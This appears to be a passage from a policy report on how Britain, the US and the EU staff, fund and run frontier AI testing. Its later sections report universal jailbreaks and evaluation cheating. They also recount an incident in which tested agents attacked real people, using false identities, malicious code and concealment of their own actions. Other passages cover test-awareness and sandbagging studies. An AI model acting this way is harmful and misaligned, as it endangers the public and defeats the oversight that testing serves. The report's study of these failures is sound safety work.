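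The draft Great American AI Act goes further and would let the commerce secretary appoint technical staff to the centre without following civil-service rules on hiring and pay, up to a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary. Obernolte and Trahan would also remove the 15-person limit on appointments under one of NIST's existing powers to hire experts. These changes would make it easier to hire quickly and in larger numbers, but pay would still be a problem because the vice president also earns much less than a senior AI researcher.

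Secondments let an agency borrow people instead of recruiting them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can temporarily take staff from universities, non-profits and government-funded research centres, and share the cost with the lender. The Act does not cover private companies, where most frontier expertise is. The Pentagon has a separate programme for borrowing staff from industry, and Salvador and colleagues propose extending it to civilian agencies. They also propose a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Two reservists would provide about as much time as one full-time employee. Reservists would have a conflict of interest when testing their own employer's models.

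Experts on short tours of duty give up private pay for only a year or two. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the centre needs enough resources to recruit talented people for such tours, FedScoop reported. The US Tech Force, a federal programme offering one- or two-year technical posts, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though few of those people may be able to test a frontier model. The main drawback is constant turnover. An agency with 150 experts on two-year terms has to replace 75 of them every year, and those who leave take their knowledge of past tests with them.

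### Why the EU has found hiring harder

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Recent advertisements offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most European standards, but rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more to someone from an AI company.

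The office also has fewer people to choose from. Its staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance their nationalities across the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has few suitable experts. Many move to the United States for higher pay, or to European AI centres such as London and Paris, rather than to Brussels. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

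AISI has had an easier time hiring, although its pay ceiling is close to the American one. It can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and its founders kept it free of much of the usual civil-service bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the EU office's €46.5 million. At least two of the EU office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. A government that copied AISI's salaries but kept slow recruitment and strict nationality rules would probably still struggle to hire.

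The office has nonetheless recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI itself. It gained another 38 people as enforcement began in August 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that authorities in the EU's member states face similar hiring obstacles and are especially short of expertise in AI agents.

The EU also buys outside help. In July 2025 it invited bids for up to €9 million of technical support in assessing risks from general-purpose models, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). At $350,000 per person per year, that would pay for one expert for about 30 years. Contractors don't have to go through the Commission's recruitment process, but the office still needs people who can tell them what to test and recognise poor work.

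### Ways to pay for an agency

Most agencies depend on annual appropriations, the money a legislature votes them each year. In the United States, a law can authorise spending without providing any money, so the centre could be authorised to spend $100 million a year and still receive $10 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, close to the cost of the limited version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities surprised much of the government. Annual votes keep an agency answerable to elected politicians, but they make it hard to promise an expert a job for three years or to start building a secure facility. The Federation of American Scientists therefore favours funding for several years at a time.

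The administration could also find much of the money without Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 per cent of it. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 per cent of that discretionary money, leaving less for NIST's other research.

One-off loans can cover a short-term funding gap. The centre's $15 million included $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, as half of a $10 million loan received over two years. Such a loan can buy equipment or pay for a first set of tests, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff, because their salaries continue after the loan runs out.

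The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a supporting foundation for NIST, a non-profit that raises private money for the agency's work. IFP sees it as a way to fund fellowships and industry partnerships, while Congress would still pay for the centre's core work. That division is sensible, because AI companies could be among the donors and might expect some influence over any testing that depended on their gifts.

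Industry fees would make companies pay for the testing their models need. Obernolte and Trahan would let the centre charge licensed auditors and frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and the centre could spend them without another vote in Congress. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year.

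The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug that requires clinical data, plus annual fees for drugs on the market. The fees are meant to add to public funding, so the FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps its contribution above a minimum. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, such as completing most standard reviews within ten months. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal.

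The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers at the FDA. According to Congress's audit office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now supply nearly half of the agency's total budget.

Critics object that these fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. The agency does not earn more by approving a drug, because the company pays either way. But the industry helps set the goals the FDA must meet, and the agency would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if Congress let the fees lapse. Deadlines may also affect decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data.

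Dependence could be worse in AI, because so few companies would pay. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of firms, but an AI agency with five equal contributors would lose a fifth of its fee income if one of them moved abroad or stopped developing frontier models. The draft act avoids one of the FDA's problems by not tying fees to review deadlines. However, it sets no minimum for public funding, so Congress could cut its own contribution as fee income grew. The section of the draft that creates the centre would also expire after three years, giving developers an early chance to lobby for easier terms.

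## How fast have government AI institutes grown?

Britain's AISI did not exist at the start of 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by early 2026. The EU AI Office took about two years to reach the 140 staff the European Commission had planned. The American centre, now called CAISI, has had the same regular budget of $10 million a year since 2024 and probably employs about 30 people.

Some of the published staffing figures cover only technical staff, while others cover all staff. Most of the budget figures are for planned rather than actual spending. The British financial year runs from April to March and the American one from October to September, so the two countries' annual budgets cover different periods.

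| Body | Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2023 | – | £100 million to start |
| AISI | May 2024 | Over 30 technical | – |
| AISI | 2025–26 | Over 100 technical | £66 million planned |
| AISI | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | – | £60 million a year planned, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| US centre | 2024 | Seven named leaders (April) | Up to $10 million |
| US centre | 2026 | About 30 (estimate) | Up to $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan |
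| US centre | 2027 | – | $27 million requested |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | About 85 (late in the year) | €46.5 million to start |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | Over 125 | – |
| EU AI Office | Mid-2026 | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | – |
| EU AI Office | August 2026 | 71 in the two enforcement units | – |
| EU AI Office | 2027 | About 40 more posts in those units | – |

### Britain

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became AISI that November. The institute had over 30 technical staff by May 2024. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), put the number at over 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026 and said the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

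The Star reported a slightly different figure in 2026, roughly 100 employees in all. Both figures can be right if the newspaper was counting mainly researchers and engineers. The institute also needs managers, policy advisers and administrators, so its full headcount is probably above 100. The official number is the better guide to how much testing it can do.

DSIT's research budget allocates AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a total of £306 million. The last four years make up the £240 million in the annual report. The Star described the institute as backed by £360 million, which cannot be an annual budget. That figure is probably a total for the institute's whole life up to 2030, because the £54 million difference would fit if AISI spent about half of its original £100 million before April 2025.

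Until October 2026, the government planned to cut AISI's budget by about 9 per cent in 2026–27 and then hold it flat while prices rose. HM Treasury then announced another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). (£240 million and £120 million add up to The Star's £360 million only by coincidence, since The Star's figure came out months earlier.) If the government spreads the new money evenly over the four years to March 2030, AISI will have £90 million a year, 50 per cent more than planned. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, so AISI's budget understates what Britain spends on the dangers AISI studies.

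A reorganisation could slow AISI even as its budget grows. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government was disbanding DSIT and setting up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such changes take 12 months, long enough for about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum.

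### The United States

Congress first provided up to $10 million for the American centre in 2024. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, the amount for 2026 was the same, out of at least $55 million for AI research at NIST. The $10 million is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less. NIST's total budget rose by $392 million in 2026, to $1.85 billion, so overall budget cuts do not explain why the centre's budget stayed flat.

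The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund brought the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million. Unless Congress acts, the budget will fall by a third when the loan runs out.

Congress has to decide on the centre's legal status and spending limit, and separately on its actual funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill the House Science Committee approved on 25 June 2026 would put the centre into law. The bill's spending limit of $20 million a year is below the president's request of $27 million for 2027. Obernolte's $100 million amendment also faced a procedural obstacle, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, because a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the centre.

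Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work as now, but slightly more of it and slightly better. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. Some members of the committee have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, which has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

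Congress had not settled the second decision by mid-November. The House's spending bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 commerce justice science and related agencies summary*. The centre's full $27 million would be less than 4 per cent of that. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 13 November that the Senate's plans would give some areas of science more than the House's, and that Congress had until 11 December to fund the government.

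Staff numbers are harder to establish than budgets. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If AISI has roughly 100 staff, the centre has about 30 at most, but it could be larger if AISI's full headcount is well above 100. The centre has also lost people, including two directors in 2026, partly for political reasons.

### The European Union

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 out of an existing directorate, so the office inherited staff. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people. It had about 85 by late 2024 and more than 125 in 2025. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that the office had passed 140, citing an answer to a question in the European Parliament.

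Many of these people do not oversee frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research, helps businesses adopt AI and coordinates policy. Two units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Together they had 71 staff when enforcement began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. More than 40 of them work in the safety unit, where most staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

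The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will grow from 71 people to about 111, well short of the 200 that Axel Voss wanted. McNeil reported that 38 recruits were joining as enforcement began, but it is unclear whether the 71 includes them. The office can also consult a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who are not employees. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific adviser, a post that was still vacant in September 2025.

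### Why comparisons between the bodies differ

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding, while ABC News puts the ratio at about eight. Both are probably right, because they use different budgets. At The Star's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million for 2025–26 was worth $88 million, which is 5.9 times the centre's $15 million, including the loan. AISI's original £60 million for 2026–27 was worth $80 million, or eight times the centre's regular $10 million.

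The ratio could soon rise or fall sharply. With £90 million a year, AISI would have 12 times the centre's regular budget, or about four and a half times the centre's budget if Congress granted the president's request for it.

These ratios compare two organisations, but each government has expertise elsewhere. In America, the National Security Agency runs the classified tests of AI hacking ability, and the Department of Energy knows far more than NIST about nuclear weapons. The American government as a whole may be less far behind than the centre's budget suggests. But the centre is still the main contact for companies that want the government to test a model, so its size limits how many models it can test and how thoroughly.

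Comparisons with the EU AI Office depend even more on the choice of figure. The office's 140 staff outnumber AISI's 100 or so technical employees, but its safety unit, the closest equivalent to AISI, is less than half AISI's size. The EU also needs the lawyers and policy staff in its compliance unit because it has to enforce the law as well as study models.

### Institutes in other countries

Most other countries' institutes have less money than AISI, and some are networks of existing organisations with few staff of their own. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's regular budget, though Canada has only about an eighth of the US population. In November 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute, which opened in 2026.

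Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. It had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology, and only part of that money goes to AI safety. South Korea placed its institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government agency for information technology and works with several ministries.

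France decided in January 2025 to coordinate four existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national computing laboratory, without creating a new legal entity. India chose a similar arrangement, in which universities and other partners carry out the research. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, links universities, state research institutes and laboratories. The association has little to do with the Cyberspace Administration's reviews of chatbots before launch. A headcount for any of these three would be a poor measure of the country's capacity, because the experts work for other organisations.

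### How long the three bodies took to double

AISI grew from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to just over 100 in March 2026. At a steady rate, that is a doubling every 13 months. Growth may have been faster for part of that time, since the institute could have passed 100 before the end of the financial year.

The EU AI Office grew from about 85 people to 140 in roughly a year and a half, a rate that doubles its staff every 25 months. The two enforcement units are due to grow from 71 people in August 2026 to 111 by the end of 2027, which would double their staff every 26 months.

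The available numbers give only a rough upper limit on how fast the American centre's staff has grown. The Commerce Department had named seven leaders for the centre by April 2024, and the centre had perhaps 30 staff in mid-2026. If those seven had been its only employees in April 2024, its staff would have doubled about every 13 months, like AISI's. It almost certainly had others, so its staff probably grew more slowly. Its regular budget has not doubled.

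### Comparing staff growth with AI progress

AI models have improved much faster than these bodies have grown. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its mainly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

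Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, while AISI's rate means not quite doubling. However, an agency does not need twice as many people to test a model that can work for twice as long, because the same team can often run an existing test on a stronger model and can use AI to write new tests and read through the results. A model with ten times the time horizon is also not ten times as dangerous, and METR's measure is a poor guide to some of the dangers that governments care about, such as help with biological weapons.

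An agency also shouldn't keep doubling forever. If AISI's technical staff grew as fast as time horizons, it would have about 1,000 people in a year and 10,000 in two, far more than the 80 to 200 experts that most proposals call for. Once an agency is large enough, its ability to keep good people and update their methods matters more than how fast it grows.

Longer tasks make it more expensive to compare a model with people, because someone has to pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks. If three experts each complete a one-hour task, the work takes three hours in total, but a 27-hour task takes them 81 hours, or about two working weeks for one person. Fifty 27-hour tasks would take more than two years of one person's working time. An agency could use fewer tasks or fewer people, but the results would be less certain.

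The comparison is more useful for thinking about delays. Officials prepared the $27 million request for the American centre before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Congress had until December to decide on it. At METR's rate, time horizons double more than twice in those eight months. The EU AI Office takes several months to recruit someone, and models may improve considerably in that time. Governments that budget once a year would do better to plan for the models they expect at the end of the process than for current ones. They could also hold money in reserve for surprises.

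### How nuclear and drug regulators grew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975 with roughly 2,000 staff. It started at that size because it took over the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. The new agency grew by about half in roughly six years, to more than 3,000 staff by the early 1980s.

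Nuclear regulators had a harder time before 1975, when electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and companies had to wait because they couldn't build a reactor without one. In most countries a shortage of AI testers doesn't delay developers, since they can release a model whether or not the government has finished testing it.

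A large staff does not guarantee competence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had more than 2,000 employees, about 20 times AISI's technical staff, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission concluded that the regulator, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

In 1960 the US drug regulator, the FDA, had only seven full-time and four part-time doctors reviewing new drugs. One of them, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The scandal helped lead to a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before selling it. The FDA as a whole grew from fewer than 1,000 employees in 1955 to roughly 4,000 in the mid-1960s, doubling about every four to five years.

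The new standard applied to new drugs almost at once, but the FDA also had to check whether drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 worked. It did not have enough experts to do this itself, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up panels of outside specialists. The panels reviewed more than 3,000 products over about three years. The FDA then had to act on their findings, and it still had not finished in 1984, 22 years after the law passed. Most of the older drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. A government that began licensing AI models would face a similar backlog of models already in use, and open-weight models would be much harder to withdraw than drugs.

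## What does a government need in order to test a frontier model?

A government evaluation usually has seven steps. Officials get access to the model, choose which dangers to test for, build tasks, elicit the model's full ability, interpret the results, report to the developer, and test again after the developer makes fixes. Getting access requires an agreement or legal authority. The other steps mostly need skilled people, computers, and a safe place to run a model without its usual safeguards.

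### Getting access

Testers with the least access send prompts to a model on the developer's servers and read its answers, as a customer would. AISI often gets a version without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what the model can do. With deeper access, testers could also inspect the model's internal computations and learn how the developer trained it. Deeper access gives better evidence, but a leak would do more damage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to work out how outsiders could use frontier models securely. Google supported the project.

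*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and that only new legislation could change that. Goodwill was enough for nearly three years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

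The arrangement broke down in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, apparently Mythos 5.1, from AISI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched two days earlier. A senior official said that the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before release, so either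 the policy was newer than the official suggested or American testers had gone first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI probably went longer without Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had withheld it before Politico's report. In those weeks Britain could test less because of a decision in Washington, even though AISI's staff and budget had not changed.

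The American government also relies on agreements. The US centre formed its first partnerships, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 it renegotiated them and added partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The executive order of 2 June 2026, with its 30 days of voluntary testing, was supposed to add a more regular procedure, but the White House still had to create it. In late June, OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. By then, officials had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had good reason to agree after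 the action against Anthropic's models.

TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that officials met technology leaders in August to finalise a review that would cover only closed models. Leaving out open-weight models makes the review less useful for safety, although governments don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download.

The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It must first consult the member states' representatives, and can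 then appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means.

No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months after enforcement began. The procedure normally starts with informal talks and requests for documents, so it is too early to judge whether the office can use the power well. The Act's duties fall on developers that place models on the EU market, so Article 92 would probably help little with a model that a company offered only to American customers or kept for its own research.

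### Choosing dangers and building tasks

No agency can test everything about every model. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose systems. Its early tests covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the ability to act as an agent, and the strength of safeguards. It has since studied how well models persuade people and whether they would sabotage safety research.

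Government testers can use classified knowledge to choose and design tests. A weapons specialist may know which practical difficulties have defeated past attempts to make a weapon, and can check whether a model helps with those rather than with textbook facts. The test questions may then be classified too. An agency that writes classified questions needs staff with security clearances, and rooms and computers approved for classified work. It also needs the developer's agreement on where the model will run, because sending the questions to the company's ordinary servers would expose them.

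Testers also have to decide whether they are measuring what a model can do or what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be. A model may give a dangerous answer to someone who only wants the right dose of a drug. Officials need the model with its normal safeguards to test for that, but they need it without those safeguards to find out whether it could plan a cyberattack.

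The simplest tasks are sets of questions with known answers. For hacking, testers also use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The most realistic tasks take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. A range takes much longer to build than a list of questions because engineers must set up the machines, plant weaknesses in them and check that an attacker can get from one end of the network to the other.

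AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, free software that it released in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts:

- a dataset of tasks, often with the correct answers;
- a "solver", which gives the model its instructions and any tools, such as a web browser or a command line;
- a "scorer", which marks the result by comparing it with the answer or by asking another model to grade it.

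With Inspect, testers can change one part of a test and keep the others, for instance by giving an old set of tasks to a new model with better tools. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Using it saves a new institute from writing its own software, but the institute still needs its own private tasks, since developers could train their models on public ones.

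### Eliciting a model's full ability

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network shows how much results depend on elicitation. AISI counts how many steps an agent completes. In March 2026 it published results for seven models on this network and on a smaller simulated industrial site, giving each attempt a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent.

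The following month, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

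In July AISI warned that developers and policymakers who relied on tests with small computing budgets could misjudge whether to release a model. Most evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model looks, which tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A hard attack involves many failed attempts, so an agent with a small budget may run out before it finds a way in. AISI said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

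The expense is still moderate for a government. Testing seven models on two ranges, with ten attempts each and 100 million tokens per attempt, would use 14 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $70,000, compared with $7,000 at 10 million tokens per attempt. The larger sum is less than half a year's pay for one American tester on the top ordinary salary. But an agency has many more than two tasks to run, and it may have to repeat them whenever the developer changes the model. AISI has released a tool that saves money by stopping a test once further attempts would add little information.

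A rule that restricts models above a certain hacking ability would therefore have to specify the testing budget, or a developer could pass by using a small one. A sensible budget would be based on what a serious attacker could afford. A criminal gang that expected to steal millions of dollars would not stop at 10 million tokens.

### Interpreting the results

Even an expensive test can leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate. This shows that Mythos can sometimes complete the attack, but not precisely how much better it is than a model that succeeds once or twice in ten attempts. An agency needs statisticians as well as hackers to avoid reading too much into small differences.

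The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders responding to the intrusion, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could conclude that Mythos was able to attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once inside, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended bank.

Agents sometimes reach the answer in ways the testers did not intend. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If an agent finds the answer in a file that an engineer forgot to hide, its score overstates its skill. To catch this, staff have to examine the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, which can be very long. AISI has built tools that help people search transcripts and decide what to read closely, but a hacking expert still has to judge whether an unexpected solution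 was a trick or a real discovery.

### Reporting to the developer and testing again

Testers usually give their findings to the developer in private, so it can fix weaknesses before criminals learn of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Some of the most serious are universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous subjects.

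By late 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though safeguards were improving. Its Frontier AI Trends Report compared two models released six months apart and found that the time AISI's experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse had risen from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so the need for hours of expert work may not remain much of an obstacle.

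A developer may block the exact attack in a tester's report but leave similar ones open. Testers therefore need access for long enough to try new variations after each fix. If officials had 30 days of access, spent two weeks on the first tests and waited ten days for the developer's repairs, they would have six days left to check those repairs.

### The July 2026 testing incident

In July 2026 a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) put members of the public at risk. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The test was meant to stay on the simulated network, but in 10 runs agents took actions against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

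AISI counted 19 actions between 25 and 28 July in which an agent went beyond its task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

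In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that other people use. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A maintainer rejected the malicious change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of actual harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

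AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first unauthorised actions had happened up to three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the agents during the test.

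Several other mistakes contributed. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared impossible to solve within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction. The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them, and none escaped from the isolated computer in which it was running.

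AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they ran, and redesign its evaluations on the assumption that a capable agent may exceed its instructions. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It called this the first phase of the work, and some testing remained paused. In its incident report, AISI had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and said it was settling the scope of an independent review by METR.

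The pause overlapped with the interruption in access, so for almost 11 weeks, from 28 July to 11 October, AISI lacked its full set of hacking tests, its usual access to new American models, or both. It still did some work during this period. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks on software projects more often than the company's earlier models, this time in simulations that could not affect real projects.

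AISI presents the discovery as part of its job, and the testing did reveal behaviour that ordinary use of the models had not. Still, an agency that tests models without their safeguards runs more dangerous versions than the public can get. More than ten countries now have similar institutes, and if each builds a testing programme quickly, some will probably make mistakes like AISI's with less experienced security staff. A new agency would be wise to set up network controls and live monitoring before it tests its first powerful agent. This makes building capacity slower and more expensive, but after a serious accident, the companies that lend the agency their models could stop trusting it.

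### What tests cannot settle

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute's October account, examines why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour might therefore mean that they are safer, or only that they behave well when they recognise a test.

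More realistic tests help only up to a point, because agents are good at working out where they are. In April AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognises a test could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tested whether evaluators would notice. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions, and another team tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on a model's answers failed when the model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined its internal computations worked better but sometimes flagged models that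 were not sandbagging. The results suggest that testers who can only send prompts would struggle to notice if a frontier model sandbagged. They do not show that frontier models sandbag by themselves, because the models in the experiment were trained to underperform.

Testers also need to know how the developer trained the model. If a company trains a model on examples that resemble a well-known honesty test, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise and pass that kind of test, and its score will be high either way. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the tests. An outsider with the training records could at least check for material that resembled the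 test.

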